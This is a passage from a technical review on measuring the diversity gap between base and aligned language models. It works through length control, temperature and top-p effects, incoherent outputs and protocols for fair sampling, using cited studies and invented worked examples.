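Both models also have to write the same kind of text. *Mind the Gap* (2025) gave base models a story to complete and aligned models an instruction to write one. Both prompts included the first 20 tokens of a human-written story, so that continuing it was the natural response. Experiments that copy this design should exclude the supplied opening from the score, since it is the same in every output.

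The study also gave aligned models the completion prompt, and found that the chat format typically lowered diversity further. Part of the diversity gap between a base model with a plain prompt and an aligned model with a chat prompt may therefore come from the format. Format can also distort quality scores. *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale* (2026) found a quality gap of 2.23 points between a base model without a chat format and its aligned version, but warns that the judge model may have marked the base model down for its plain formatting as well as for worse content.

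Many aligned models write out their reasoning before they answer. Karouzos and colleagues removed this reasoning before computing any score, and allowed every model 32,768 tokens. A low cap would have undermined this procedure. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Qwen3-8B used all of its 256 tokens on reasoning, so removing the reasoning would have left nothing to score.

Deleting the reasoning does not undo its influence on the answer. Karouzos and colleagues tested for this influence by making their reasoning models answer directly. Embedding distance stayed about as low on almost every task. On stories it rose by 0.046, far less than the 0.34 it had lost in training.

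Stock phrases require more judgement. An aligned model may begin every answer with "Sure, here is" and end by offering more help. Removing these phrases makes sense in a study of ideas, but a study of what users read should keep them. The experimenter should choose the cleaning rules before seeing any scores, apply them to both models and report the results with and without cleaning.

### Asking for a length in the prompt

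A length target in the prompt is easy to add and avoids truncating outputs, but models follow it only approximately. Deshpande and colleagues asked two aligned models, Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-2-7B, to rewrite a short story in exactly as many words as their first version. Over 200,000 pairs, the lengths matched closely on average, but the difference had a standard deviation of 11 words. In a later test, Llama's stories averaged 123 words and Olmo's 74, so individual errors of 10% or more must have been common. A base model may ignore the target altogether, so a prompt alone rarely equalises length.

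### Truncating to a common length

Cutting every output to the same number of tokens is easy and guarantees equal length, but the score then describes only how the outputs begin, and openings are not typical of whole texts. For example, Yang and colleagues found a gap in branching factor of up to tenfold at the start of outputs but only two- to fivefold overall, so comparing only openings would exaggerate the gap.

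Truncation also gives stock openings more weight. In 20,000 stories from Llama and Olmo, Deshpande and colleagues found that the most common grammatical pattern was a preposition followed by a word such as "a" or "the", as in "At the". It occurred in 15,782 stories, and 23% of its occurrences were at the start of a story.

Truncation can change the ranking of models. In the truncation test from *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity*, shortening the CNN/DailyMail summaries made Llama-2 the most repetitive of the six models by compression ratio, a position StableLM had held before. Llama-2's ratio rose from 2.54 to 2.96, although shorter texts normally compress less. The openings of its summaries may have been more alike than the full summaries. However, its ratio fell on the other news dataset, so the cause is uncertain.

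According to the study, truncation has two more drawbacks. It misses repetition towards the end of long texts, and adding a model with shorter outputs means truncating and rescoring all the others, which is impossible without those models' outputs.

Scoring at several cut-offs shows how much a result depends on the opening of each output. Yang and colleagues did this to compare reasoning models with aligned models that answer directly, and found a lower branching factor for the reasoning models at every cut-off. As the cut-off increases, more outputs are too short to reach it, so the experimenter should report how many remain from each model.

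With embedding-based scores, the encoder's input limit can cause unintended truncation. In *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale*, the more verbose models produced outputs that exceeded this limit.

### Matching outputs by length

Matching keeps only outputs that have a counterpart of similar length from the other model. It preserves whole texts. But if the aligned model usually writes more, the comparison uses unusually long outputs from the base model and unusually short ones from the aligned model.

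Close matches in length can be rare. Deshpande and colleagues wanted pairs of exactly equal length but found very few, so they allowed a difference of up to five words. This limit and their rules on quality and diversity left just over 3,000 of 200,000 pairs in the smallest dataset.

They used these pairs to train a model to prefer the more varied story in each pair. With the length rule, the preferred stories were only 1.35 words shorter on average, or 0.90 in a version that replaced entropy with the type-token ratio, which takes less computation. The five-word limit guarantees a small difference, so the evidence of bias is the 50-word difference they found when selecting by entropy without the limit.

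### One dataset, opposite answers

Suppose a base model and an aligned model each write four outputs for one prompt. In the table, each letter stands for a sentence, and the same letter means the same sentence.

| Output | Base model | Aligned model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A B | S I J K |
| 2 | C D | S L M N |
| 3 | E F X Y | S O P Q R |
| 4 | G H X Y | S T U V W |

The aligned model always opens with the same sentence, S. The base model's two longer outputs run on into the same unrelated text, X Y. The distance between two outputs is

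distance = 1 − 2 × shared sentences / total sentences in both outputs

Averaging this distance over all pairs of outputs from the same model gives a per-prompt diversity score:

| Method | Base | Aligned | Aligned minus base |
|---|---|---|---|
| No length control | 0.92 | 0.78 | −0.14 |
| Truncate all outputs to two sentences | 1.00 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| Keep only outputs with a match of equal length | 0.50 | 0.75 | +0.25 |
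| Pair outputs in order of length, then cut each pair to the shorter | 0.92 | 0.65 | −0.26 |

Truncation removes X Y, the only text the base model repeats, and makes S half of every aligned output. Matching keeps only the four-sentence outputs, which are outputs 3 and 4 from the base model and outputs 1 and 2 from the aligned model. After matching, X Y is half of each base output and S is a quarter of each aligned output.

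The order of the steps also matters. If the experimenter first deleted X Y as run-on text, every base output would have two sentences and no aligned output would match.

### Three model pairs at equal length

In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026) combined matching with truncation, much as in the last row of the table. They compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on multiple-choice questions. For each question they sampled five rationales (short explanations of an answer) at T = 0.7 with a cap of 100 tokens.

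The tuned models wrote longer rationales on every benchmark. For the controlled comparison, Proskurina and colleagues took 1,200 questions from CommonsenseQA and kept those on which both versions of a model chose the same answer. For these questions, they kept only rationales that supported that answer, in equal numbers for the two versions. They then paired the rationales by length and truncated the longer one in each pair to match the shorter.

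The next table shows how each score changed from the base to the tuned version. It uses 1 − self-BLEU, so a fall in either score means less diversity.

| Model | Questions kept | Distinct-2, no control | Distinct-2, controlled | 1 − self-BLEU, no control | 1 − self-BLEU, controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 1,104 | −0.034 | −0.001 | −0.080 | −0.036 |
| Mistral | 904 | +0.031 | +0.050 | −0.088 | −0.069 |
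| Llama | 1,065 | +0.022 | +0.053 | −0.041 | −0.012 |

With the controls, distinct-2 rose for Mistral and Llama and stayed flat for Qwen, while 1 − self-BLEU fell for all three. The controls moved every figure in the tuned model's favour and reduced the fall in 1 − self-BLEU by 22% to 71%. These changes can't be attributed to length alone. Rationales for different answers are likely to share fewer phrases, so restricting the comparison to one answer could also have lowered the base model's diversity.

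The procedure may understate the remaining similarity between the tuned models' rationales. In the published samples, most rationales end with a sentence such as "the correct answer is B". Cutting both texts in a pair to the length of the shorter one would usually remove this sentence from the tuned model's text and leave it in the base model's.

### Why two scores can disagree at equal length

Unlike self-BLEU, distinct-2 also penalises repetition within a single text. If tuning reduces repetition within each rationale but makes the rationales more alike, distinct-2 can indicate more diversity while self-BLEU indicates less.

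Suppose the base and tuned versions of a model each write five rationales of 100 word pairs. Each base rationale contains 60 different pairs and shares none with the others, so distinct-2 is 300/500, or 0.60. Each tuned rationale contains 90 different pairs, of which 25 occur in all five rationales and 65 occur in no other. The total is 25 + 5 × 65 = 350 different pairs, so distinct-2 is 0.70. The tuned version scores as more diverse, even though only its rationales share word pairs.

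Proskurina and colleagues do not report repetition within single rationales, so this is only a possible explanation of their result. Calculating distinct-2 separately for each rationale would test it. Self-BLEU is the more relevant of the two scores for per-prompt diversity, and all three tuned models were still less diverse by that measure.

### Scoring a fixed token budget

Another approach is to score the same total amount of text from each model. *RLCD* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023) scored 10,000 words from the base model LLaMA-7B and from each of several aligned versions, using at most 20 words from any output. The 20-word limit also kept run-on text from dominating the base model's score. LLaMA's story outlines averaged 159 tokens, mainly because formatting errors made many run to the 300-token cap.

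On requests for help or advice, distinct-2 was 76.5% for LLaMA and 80.9% for the version trained with the paper's own method. But on prompts that tested harmlessness, it was 74.0% for LLaMA and 42.5% for the trained version. Yang, Klein and colleagues attribute this second gap to repetitive wording in refusals. Refusals tend to open alike, so the 20-word limit may have enlarged the gap. The outputs answered different prompts, so the scores measure diversity across prompts.

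If a fixed word budget doesn't limit the length of each output, the model that writes shorter outputs contributes more of them. With 600 words per prompt, a base model that writes 100 words at a time contributes six outputs, and an aligned model that writes 300 contributes two, so its sample can contain at most two kinds of answer. A fixed budget is therefore better for word counts over a large pool of text than for per-prompt diversity.

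### Regression on length

Regression keeps every output and adjusts the scores afterwards. For per-prompt diversity, the data have one row for each combination of model and prompt, and the simplest version is

score = a + b × aligned + c × average length

Here "aligned" is 1 for the aligned model and 0 for the base model, so b is the estimated gap at equal length. This assumes that the score changes linearly with length, with the same slope for both models. Adding an aligned × length term allows different slopes, but the estimated gap then depends on length.

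The estimate is least reliable where the models' lengths do not overlap. The random source with 1,000 equally likely words has a distinct-1 of 0.95 at 100 words and 0.79 at 500. A straight line through these points predicts a little under 0.2 at 2,000 words, but the true value is 0.43. If both models drew from this source, but the base model wrote between 100 and 500 words and the aligned model wrote 2,000, the regression would give the aligned model a false advantage of about 0.25. Flexible curves, such as those in Cheng and colleagues' regression, can fit a bend within the observed lengths, but the data do not determine their shape beyond that range. A plot of both length distributions shows where they overlap, and therefore where the data support the estimate.

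### Diversity Decile

Deshpande and colleagues rank each text among others of the same length, so they don't have to choose a curve. They collected 800,000 stories from Llama and Olmo, grouped them by word count and calculated a diversity index, such as the type-token ratio, for each story. Within each word count, they divided the scores into ten equal groups, numbered 0 to 9. A new 120-word story that scores higher than 83% of the 120-word stories gets a Diversity Decile of 8.

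This adjustment was necessary because matching the training pairs by length had not kept the models' outputs at equal length. Llama's stories grew from 123 to 139 words after training on the length-matched pairs, but shrank to 111 after training on pairs selected without a length rule.

The deciles of 70 stories per model were averaged before and after training. For Olmo-2-7B, training on length-matched pairs raised the average decile on every index except Maas, where it fell slightly. The gains were also larger than those from pairs without a length rule, although the paper is inconsistent about whether this held for the type-token ratio with the less resource-intensive selection method. The fall on Maas may itself be a gain, since a lower Maas value means more diversity and the paper is inconsistent about the index's direction.

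Both the original and the retrained models were aligned, so these results do not measure the effect of alignment. The indices also describe wording within single stories. Deshpande and colleagues did not calculate deciles for their main embedding-based score. That score tends to favour longer texts, so greater length may explain part of its reported improvement.

Diversity Decile can understate the difference between a base model and an aligned one if the reference set contains only their outputs. If the two models' output lengths never overlapped, each output would be compared only with outputs from its own model, and both models would average 4.5 however different they were. With partial overlap, the scores would still understate the gap. An independent reference set, such as human texts covering the full range of lengths, would avoid this problem.

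## Why the same temperature treats the two models differently

Even when two models write at equal length, the diversity gap between them changes with the temperature. Dividing every logit by T has the same effect as raising each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to 1:

probability of token i at temperature T = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

Because alignment has already changed the probabilities, the same T has a different effect on each model.

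### One token with four options

Suppose a base model gives four possible tokens probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. It has 3.6 effective options, measured as the exponential of the entropy. Now suppose alignment cubes these probabilities and rescales them to 0.64, 0.27, 0.08 and 0.01, which leaves 2.4 effective options. Sampling the aligned model at T = 3 takes the cube root of each probability and rescales the results, which restores the base distribution exactly. At any temperature T, the aligned model has the same distribution as the base model at T/3.

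| Temperature for both models | Effective options, base | Effective options, aligned | Base divided by aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.82 | 1.07 | 1.69 |
| 0.6 | 3.15 | 1.82 | 1.73 |
| 1 | 3.60 | 2.43 | 1.48 |
| 1.5 | 3.80 | 2.94 | 1.29 |
| 3 | 3.94 | 3.60 | 1.10 |

The base model has 73% more effective options than the aligned model at T = 0.6 but only 10% more at T = 3. The gap disappears at both extremes because each model approaches one effective option as T falls towards zero and four as T rises.

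### When no temperature restores the base model

A single temperature can undo alignment at a given step only if alignment raised every probability to the same power. Temperature never changes how the tokens rank by probability, so it cannot restore the base distribution if alignment changed that ranking.

Training against a reward can change the order. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, analyse the distribution that RLHF would reach if its training fully succeeded:

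π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

Here π_ref(y) is the probability of a whole output y before this training, r(y) is its reward, and β sets the penalty for moving away from the original model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on ranked pairs of answers without a separate reward model, has the same optimum. π_ref is usually an instruction-tuned model, but the next example uses a base model for simplicity. It has three possible outputs and β = 0.1.

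| Output | Base probability | Reward | exp(r/β) | Aligned probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.1 | 2.72 | 0.29 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.2 | 7.39 | 0.53 |

Raising the temperature brings the three aligned probabilities closer to one third each, but A never becomes more likely than C. The effective number of outputs is 2.80 for the base model and 2.73 for the aligned one. Applying a temperature of about 1.2 to the aligned model's probabilities for whole outputs would raise its number to 2.80. The two models would then have the same diversity score while favouring opposite outputs.

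Reward training can also sharpen a distribution severely. Suppose a model gives two outputs equal probability and 80% of raters prefer the first, a ratio of 4 to 1. With β = 0.1, the optimal trained model has that ratio raised to the tenth power, so it picks the first output about a million times as often as the second. Sampling at a temperature of 10 would restore the raters' 80/20 split, but not the model's original 50/50.

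*3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (Ansari, 2026) provides evidence that instruction tuning changes how models rank possible answers. Ansari asked open models for a random integer and calculated the probability of each possible answer directly, which avoids sampling error. For numbers from 1 to 30, the most likely answer differed between the base and tuned versions in 12 of 15 pairs. The base version of Qwen3-1.7B was most likely to answer 17, with a probability of 0.178. The tuned version answered 17 with a probability of only 0.0004 and 15 with a probability close to 1. Part of the change may come from the prompts, because the base models were given two worked examples and the tuned models a chat prompt.

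Even when the order is right, the necessary temperature may be unusable. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o to draw answers from stated distributions. When the target was 70% A and 30% B, it answered A in all 200 calls. Across their targets, the gap between the two highest logits ranged from 3.75 to more than 16. A gap of 14 makes one token about 1.2 million times as likely as the other. Turning that into a 70/30 split would require

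T = 14 / ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 17

The interface allowed a maximum temperature of 2, and the less likely answer would still appear in fewer than one call in 1,000 at that setting. A temperature of 17 would also make the rest of the vocabulary far more likely. A token whose logit is 30 below the top one would have about a sixth of the top token's probability, and a vocabulary can contain tens of thousands of such tokens.

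Jang and colleagues also compared three base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Both versions missed the target distributions, but the tuned versions were further off on average in all three families. However, the tuned Llama-3.1-8B was closer than its base model on the 70/30 target.

### Scaling tokens and scaling whole outputs

The reward formula describes whole outputs, but sampling software applies temperature to one token at a time. For an output y of L tokens, the two methods give:

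token-level probability = Pr(y)^(1/T) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_L)

sequence-level probability = Pr(y)^(1/T) / Z

Dividing by Zₜ makes the probabilities at step t sum to 1, while dividing by Z makes the probabilities of all possible outputs sum to 1. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that the methods agree only if the product of the Zₜ values is the same for every output. This product usually varies between outputs because each Zₜ depends on the text so far.

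Suppose a model begins with "a" 40% of the time and "b" 60%. It always follows "a" with "c", and follows "b" with "d" or "e" equally often.

| Output | Original probability | T = 0.5 at each token | T = 0.5 on whole outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| a c | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.47 |
| b d | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| b e | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.26 |

Sequence-level scaling squares the probabilities of the three outputs, which favours "a c", the most likely one. Token-level scaling squares the first-token probabilities, 0.4 and 0.6, which favours "b", and leaves "d" and "e" equally likely after it. Lowering the temperature at the token level therefore makes "a c" less likely and the probabilities of the three outputs slightly more even.

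Karan and Du (2025) prove in *Reasoning with Sampling* that, in general, sequence-level sharpening accounts for how probability divides among later continuations, unlike token-level sharpening. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) shows that the two methods scale the final token in the same way, because nothing follows it.

Because of this difference, an ordinary temperature setting may not recover the base model's probabilities even if alignment only sharpened them. If alignment cubed the whole-output probabilities in this example, sampling the aligned model at a token-level temperature of 3 would give 0.51, 0.24 and 0.24 instead of the original 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30.

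Exact sequence-level temperature is impractical for long texts because it requires a sum over every possible output. Karan and Du approximate it by repeatedly rewriting parts of a text and deciding whether to keep each change. Slocum and colleagues instead train a model to behave as if it had a higher sequence-level temperature. They applied this method and DPO to Mistral-7B-Instruct and compared the resulting models' stories about a doctor. The DPO model tended to reuse one name for the doctor. Sampling it at T = 1.4 produced more variety but also many non-words. Their method, at a sequence-level temperature of 2, increased variety with much less damage to the text.

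### Top-p, the order of operations and default settings

The effect of top-p also depends on the shape of the distribution. In the four-option example, top-p with p = 0.85 keeps three of the base model's tokens, because the probabilities of the first two add up to only 0.70. It keeps two of the aligned model's tokens, whose probabilities add up to 0.91. After rescaling, the base model has 2.89 effective options and the aligned model has 1.84, so the ratio rises from 1.48 to 1.57. Truncation can instead narrow the gap if the base model has a long tail of unlikely tokens.

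The order of temperature and top-p affects which tokens remain. If the software applies T = 3 to the aligned model first, it restores the base distribution, and top-p then keeps three tokens. If it applies top-p first, only two tokens remain, and T = 3 changes their probabilities to 0.57 and 0.43 without restoring the third token. At temperatures below 1, applying temperature first can instead remove more tokens. With T = 0.4, the base model keeps two tokens if temperature comes first and three if top-p comes first.

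Software packages differ in whether they apply temperature or truncation first. La Rosa (2026) reports in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* that llama.cpp, a program for running open models, truncates first by default. La Rosa's main tests applied temperature first. Reversing the order changed accuracy by at most four percentage points at T = 0.7 and T = 1, but La Rosa did not measure diversity. The order makes no difference for top-k sampling, which keeps a fixed number of the most likely tokens, because temperature does not change how tokens rank.

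Default temperatures also vary. In July 2026, La Rosa found a default of 0.6 in the settings file for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 0.8 in llama.cpp, and 1.0 in the documentation for the OpenAI and Anthropic interfaces. Mistral's documentation for its instruction-tuned models suggested 0.15. A comparison that leaves each system at its default may therefore use different temperatures. In the four-option example, sampling the base model at T = 1 and the aligned model at T = 0.6 would raise the ratio of effective options from 1.5 to 2.0.

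Ansari calculated the effects of truncation and instruction tuning separately. For numbers from 1 to 30, the study measured each distribution's distance from uniform as the share of probability that would have to move to make all 30 answers equally likely. At T = 1, top-p of 0.95 increased this distance by a median of 0.035 and at most 0.082. Without truncation, instruction tuning increased it by 0.115 to 0.831, so top-p cannot explain why the tuned models concentrated on a few numbers.

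The median combines base and tuned models, so it does not show which kind top-p affected more. A uniform distribution over 30 numbers would move by 0.033, because a top-p of 0.95 would remove one number. A model that almost always gives the same answer would hardly change.

Ansari found one much larger effect at T = 0.7, where top-p reduced the possible answers from the tuned Qwen3-0.6B from 30 to 5 on one computer and to 11 on another. The counts differed because the two computers rounded numbers differently, which moved some answers across the cut-off. At T = 1, both computers kept 21 answers.

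These small median effects do not carry over to long texts, where truncation acts at every token. Suppose, with invented numbers, that top-p removes an average of 3% of a base model's probability at each step and 0.2% of an aligned model's. Over 300 tokens, about one in 9,000 of the base model's untruncated outputs would contain no removed tokens, compared with 55% of the aligned model's. Many of the base model outputs that truncation rules out might still differ from a permitted output by only a few words.

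### When incoherent text counts as diversity

At T = 1 without truncation, a base model may drift into incoherent text, and the risk grows with output length. If each token has a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a drift, 26% of 300-token outputs and 63% of 1,000-token outputs will contain at least one such drift.

In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) found evidence of such drift in base models with 410 million to 72 billion parameters. The models continued Wikipedia articles, stories and code for up to 1,024 tokens. Their entropy per token rose as they wrote, although their average uncertainty about each next token of human-written text stayed level or fell slightly. Larger models were only slightly better on articles and stories, so a bigger base model would not solve the problem.

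Cao and colleagues suggest that a rare token can lead a model into unfamiliar text, where its next predictions become less certain. This raises entropy scores and may also raise distinct-n and embedding distance, because each output breaks down differently. Part of a base model's diversity advantage may therefore come from incoherence. Aligned models can instead have too little entropy. Instruction tuning lowered it, and the largest tuned models ended up with less than would match their uncertainty about human text.

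In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, the embedding distance between outputs kept rising with temperature, but a judge model's ratings of content diversity fell at the highest temperatures. A judge may rate outputs as similar when all of them are incoherent, even if an encoder places them far apart.

Aligned models can also become incoherent at temperatures only slightly above 1. La Rosa tested 13 tuned models on multiple-choice questions, and six lost 17 to 38 percentage points of accuracy when T rose from 0.7 to 1.3. More of their answers reached the token limit or contained no identifiable choice, while the share of completed wrong answers did not rise. In a sample of Llama-3.1-8B's outputs that had reached the limit, a judge model classified all those from T = 1.3 as degenerate and all those from T = 0.7 as coherent but unfinished.

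The type of post-training matters too. Hermes-3-8B lost 19 points and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost 38, although both come from the same base model. A temperature that suits one aligned model may therefore produce mostly broken text from another with the same base.

### Measured gaps and sensitivity to settings

Yang and colleagues combined T = 1 with top-p of 0.9, which reduced the risk of incoherence. They found a two- to fivefold gap in branching factor overall and up to a tenfold gap at the start. They drew 50 outputs per prompt, which they note misses some rare, uncertain continuations. This makes the absolute values too low, but they expect the ratios between models to be more reliable.

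Their branching factors usually fell as the text went on, whereas Cao and colleagues found that entropy rose. Top-p is a likely reason for the difference because it removes many of the rare tokens that could start a drift, although the prompts also differed.

Yang and colleagues also tested how sampling settings affected accuracy on science and mathematics questions:

| Model | T = 0.6, top-p 0.9 | T = 0.6, no top-p | T = 1, top-p 0.9 | T = 1, no top-p |
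|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B, base | 78.0% | 74.0% | 72.0% | 63.5% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 78.5% | 77.6% | 77.5% | 75.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 54.0% | 53.5% | 47.0% | 37.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.0% | 61.5% | 57.5% | 50.5% |

The larger base model lost 19% of its accuracy from the first setting to the last, while its aligned version lost 3%. Yang and colleagues attribute this to aligned models having fewer plausible tokens to choose from, so temperature and top-p have less effect. The pattern is less clear in the smaller pair, where the base model lost 31% and the aligned version 20%. These losses are in accuracy, so they do not show how much a diversity score would change.

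At T = 0.6 and top-p = 0.9, the branching factors on these questions were 1.35 for the smaller base model and 1.31 for its aligned version. This gap is far smaller than in the main comparison at T = 1. The main comparison also covered other tasks, so the smaller gap can't be attributed to temperature alone.

Matching the models by temperature is also difficult because the gap between them varies within an output. A temperature high enough to undo a tenfold narrowing in the opening words could make the rest of the text too random, while one suited to the later text would leave the openings too similar.

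Yang and colleagues tested the role of early words by having the base model Llama-3-70B write answers while a smaller aligned model supplied one word whenever the base model's most likely token had a low probability. Most of these words came early in the output, and the base model's branching factor fell quickly. Yang and colleagues conclude that alignment may work partly by choosing openings, such as "Sure", that lead to predictable continuations already present in the base model. However, some of the fall may come from the design, because the aligned model supplied words where the base model was least certain.

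By contrast, an unexpected event in a planning task, such as a cart blocking a robot's route, raised the branching factor, as random tokens had in their earlier experiment. The increase was smaller in the more heavily aligned models. The number of plausible next tokens can therefore change considerably within one output, even at a fixed temperature.

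## Choosing sampling settings for a fair comparison

The same temperature affects base and aligned models differently, so using it for both does not guarantee a fair comparison. Researchers can instead use each model's recommended settings, compare the models across a range of temperatures, or tune the temperatures until the models match in entropy or quality, but the method they choose can determine which model looks more diverse.

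### One invented sweep

Suppose an experimenter draws ten outputs per prompt at several temperatures without truncation, sorts them into kinds of answer and marks each output as acceptable or not. The averages are:

| Model and temperature | Kinds of answer | Acceptable outputs | Kinds among acceptable outputs | Entropy per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, 0.6 | 5.0 | 50% | 2.6 | 0.8 |
| Base, 0.8 | 6.2 | 45% | 2.9 | 1.2 |
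| Base, 1.0 | 8.0 | 30% | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| Base, 1.2 | 9.2 | 10% | 0.9 | 2.9 |
| Aligned, 0.6 | 2.0 | 95% | 1.9 | 0.3 |
| Aligned, 1.0 | 3.0 | 90% | 2.7 | 0.6 |
| Aligned, 1.2 | 4.2 | 80% | 3.4 | 1.2 |
| Aligned, 1.4 | 6.5 | 50% | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| Aligned, 1.6 | 8.5 | 15% | 1.3 | 3.0 |

Five protocols, the last in two versions, give these results:

| Protocol | Settings compared | Base | Aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
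| Equal temperature | Both at T = 1 | 8.0 | 3.0 |
| Recommended settings | Base at T = 1, aligned at T = 0.6 | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| Sweep against quality | All temperatures | Ahead when fewer than about 36% of outputs are acceptable | Ahead when more are acceptable |
| Equal entropy | Base at T = 1, aligned at T = 1.4 | 8.0 | 6.5 |
| Equal quality | Base at T = 0.6, aligned at T = 1.4 | 5.0 | 6.5 |
| Acceptable outputs only | Both at T = 1 | 2.6 | 2.7 |

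### Equal temperature and top-p

The experimenter picks one temperature and one top-p value before seeing any scores, then uses them with the same K for both models. This protocol is suited to measuring what training changed under fixed sampling settings. At T = 1 without truncation, it compares the distributions the models learned.

The size of the gap depends on the temperature. In the invented sweep, the base model gives 2.5 times as many kinds of answer as the aligned model at T = 0.6, 2.7 times as many at T = 1 and 2.2 times as many at T = 1.2. Repeating the comparison at two or three temperatures shows how much the gap varies.

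A shared temperature may also suit one model better than the other. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) sampled base models and reinforcement-learned versions of them at T = 0.6 with top-p of 0.95, as did the Olmo 3 post-training study. They chose T = 0.6 because the base model's accuracy dropped above T = 1, while the trained model's stayed fairly stable. These settings keep the base model's output coherent, but they also sharpen the distributions of both models being compared.

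### Recommended settings

To compare systems as people use them, the experimenter takes each model's temperature and top-p from its documentation or settings file and notes the source and date. If a base model has no recommended settings, the experimenter has to choose them and justify the choice.

Running both models at both temperatures would separate the effect of the model from that of its settings, but the split depends on which is changed first. In the invented sweep, the base model at its recommended T = 1 gives 6.0 more kinds of answer than the aligned model at its recommended T = 0.6. If we switch models first, the switch accounts for 5.0 of that gap and lowering the temperature accounts for 1.0. If we lower the temperature first, each change accounts for 3.0. The settings therefore account for either a sixth or half of the gap.

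If the documentation gives no useful values, the experimenter can search for the best settings for each model. The search should use different prompts from the final test and give both models the same number of trials. *Intent Factored Generation* (Ahmed, Berdica and colleagues, 2025) did this to compare two ways of sampling from one coding model. The researchers tuned the temperatures on 110 programming problems, with ten trials for each method, and tested the best settings on 182 later problems. For ordinary sampling, the temperature that most often gave at least one correct program in ten attempts was 0.52. A search for the greatest variety could have found a different temperature.

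### A temperature sweep against quality

A sweep avoids choosing a single temperature:

1. Sample each model at several temperatures, up to the point where its quality collapses. The range can differ between the models.
2. Draw the same number of outputs at every temperature, and score both diversity and quality.
3. Plot diversity against quality with one curve per model, and compare the curves at the same quality.

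This shows what each model can produce when the user is free to adjust the temperature. The curves may cross, as they do in the invented sweep. In that sweep, the base model does better for a user who can discard two outputs in three, but only the aligned model can produce a set in which 80% are acceptable.

Researchers often draw only the Pareto frontier, the set of points that no other setting of the same model beats on both diversity and quality. Ahmed and colleagues plotted such frontiers for two models they trained from Qwen-2.5-7B on the same preference data. One model answered directly. The other wrote keywords first, so the keywords could be sampled at a high temperature and the answer at a lower one. A language model judged which answers were similar, and the diversity score was the entropy of the resulting groups. At every level of diversity, the keyword model received a higher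 average score from a reward model.

In a second experiment, they trained models to write reader comments on news articles and sampled 15 comments for each of 100 articles at temperatures from 0.5 to 1.3. At high levels of diversity, the keyword method again gave more coherent text than direct sampling. These experiments compare trained models with each other, so they do not measure the effect of alignment, but they show that a frontier depends on the sampling method as well as the model. An aligned model that does badly under ordinary sampling may do better with another method.

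A frontier keeps only the best points, so a method with more settings to try has more chances to score well by chance. The keyword models had two temperatures to vary, while the direct models had one. Choosing the frontier settings on one set of prompts and scoring them on another would remove this advantage.

A sweep also needs a quality score that works on broken text. Ahmed and colleagues tried using GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 to pick the better of two responses, but dropped this measure because neither model did so reliably when one or both responses no longer resembled natural language. They also used a reward model, but they had trained it on the same preference data as the models it scored. In a comparison between a base model and an aligned one, such a reward model would favour the aligned model, which had learned from those preferences.

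*Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale* measured how raising the temperature affects answer quality. It tested Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 120 open-ended prompts at T = 1 and T = 1.5, and a judge model scored the answers from 1 to 10. It also tested whether the variety was useful by having a program group the outputs by meaning and return the most central output of the largest group. If the outputs differ in quality, the returned output may be better than one drawn at random.

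| Comparison | Change in judge score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from choosing among outputs at T = 1 | +0.22 | +0.03 to +0.40 |
| Gain from choosing among outputs at T = 1.5 | +0.17 | −0.11 to +0.42 |
| Raising T from 1 to 1.5, single output | −0.81 | −1.07 to −0.56 |
| Choosing at T = 1.5, compared with a single output at T = 1 | −0.64 | −0.93 to −0.37 |

The higher temperature recovered some diversity, but the loss of quality was nearly five times the gain from choosing among the outputs. This is good evidence against using T = 1.5 to improve one final answer from this model. It is weaker evidence about brainstorming, because the program returns the most typical answer and discards the unusual ones that a brainstorming user may want. The study tested only two temperatures, so it can't show whether a smaller increase, such as T = 1.2, would have given a better trade-off between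 diversity and quality.

### Temperatures tuned to equal entropy

An experimenter who suspects that an aligned model is merely more certain about each token can remove that difference by measuring one model's average entropy per token at a reference temperature, then adjusting the other model's temperature until its entropy matches. The models then need to be compared on a different score, because entropy rate and branching factor will be equal or nearly so after the adjustment.

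The measured difference in diversity depends on the entropy at which the models are matched. In the invented sweep, the base model gives 6.2 kinds of answer and the aligned model gives 4.2 when both are matched at an entropy of 1.2. The gap narrows at 1.8, where they give 8.0 and 6.5. Models with the same average entropy can also differ by varying amounts at different points in a text.

Yue and colleagues used this protocol to find out why reinforcement learning seemed to narrow the range of problems that a model could solve. The training rewarded Qwen2.5-7B for correct final answers in mathematics. They measured the range with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If n attempts at a problem include c correct ones, the estimate for that problem is

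pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

where C counts combinations, as it does in HD-D. In one of their training runs, pass@1 on a set of test problems rose from 10.2% for the base model to 28.3%, but pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 63.9%. The trained model was far more likely to succeed at the first attempt, yet failed more often in all 256.

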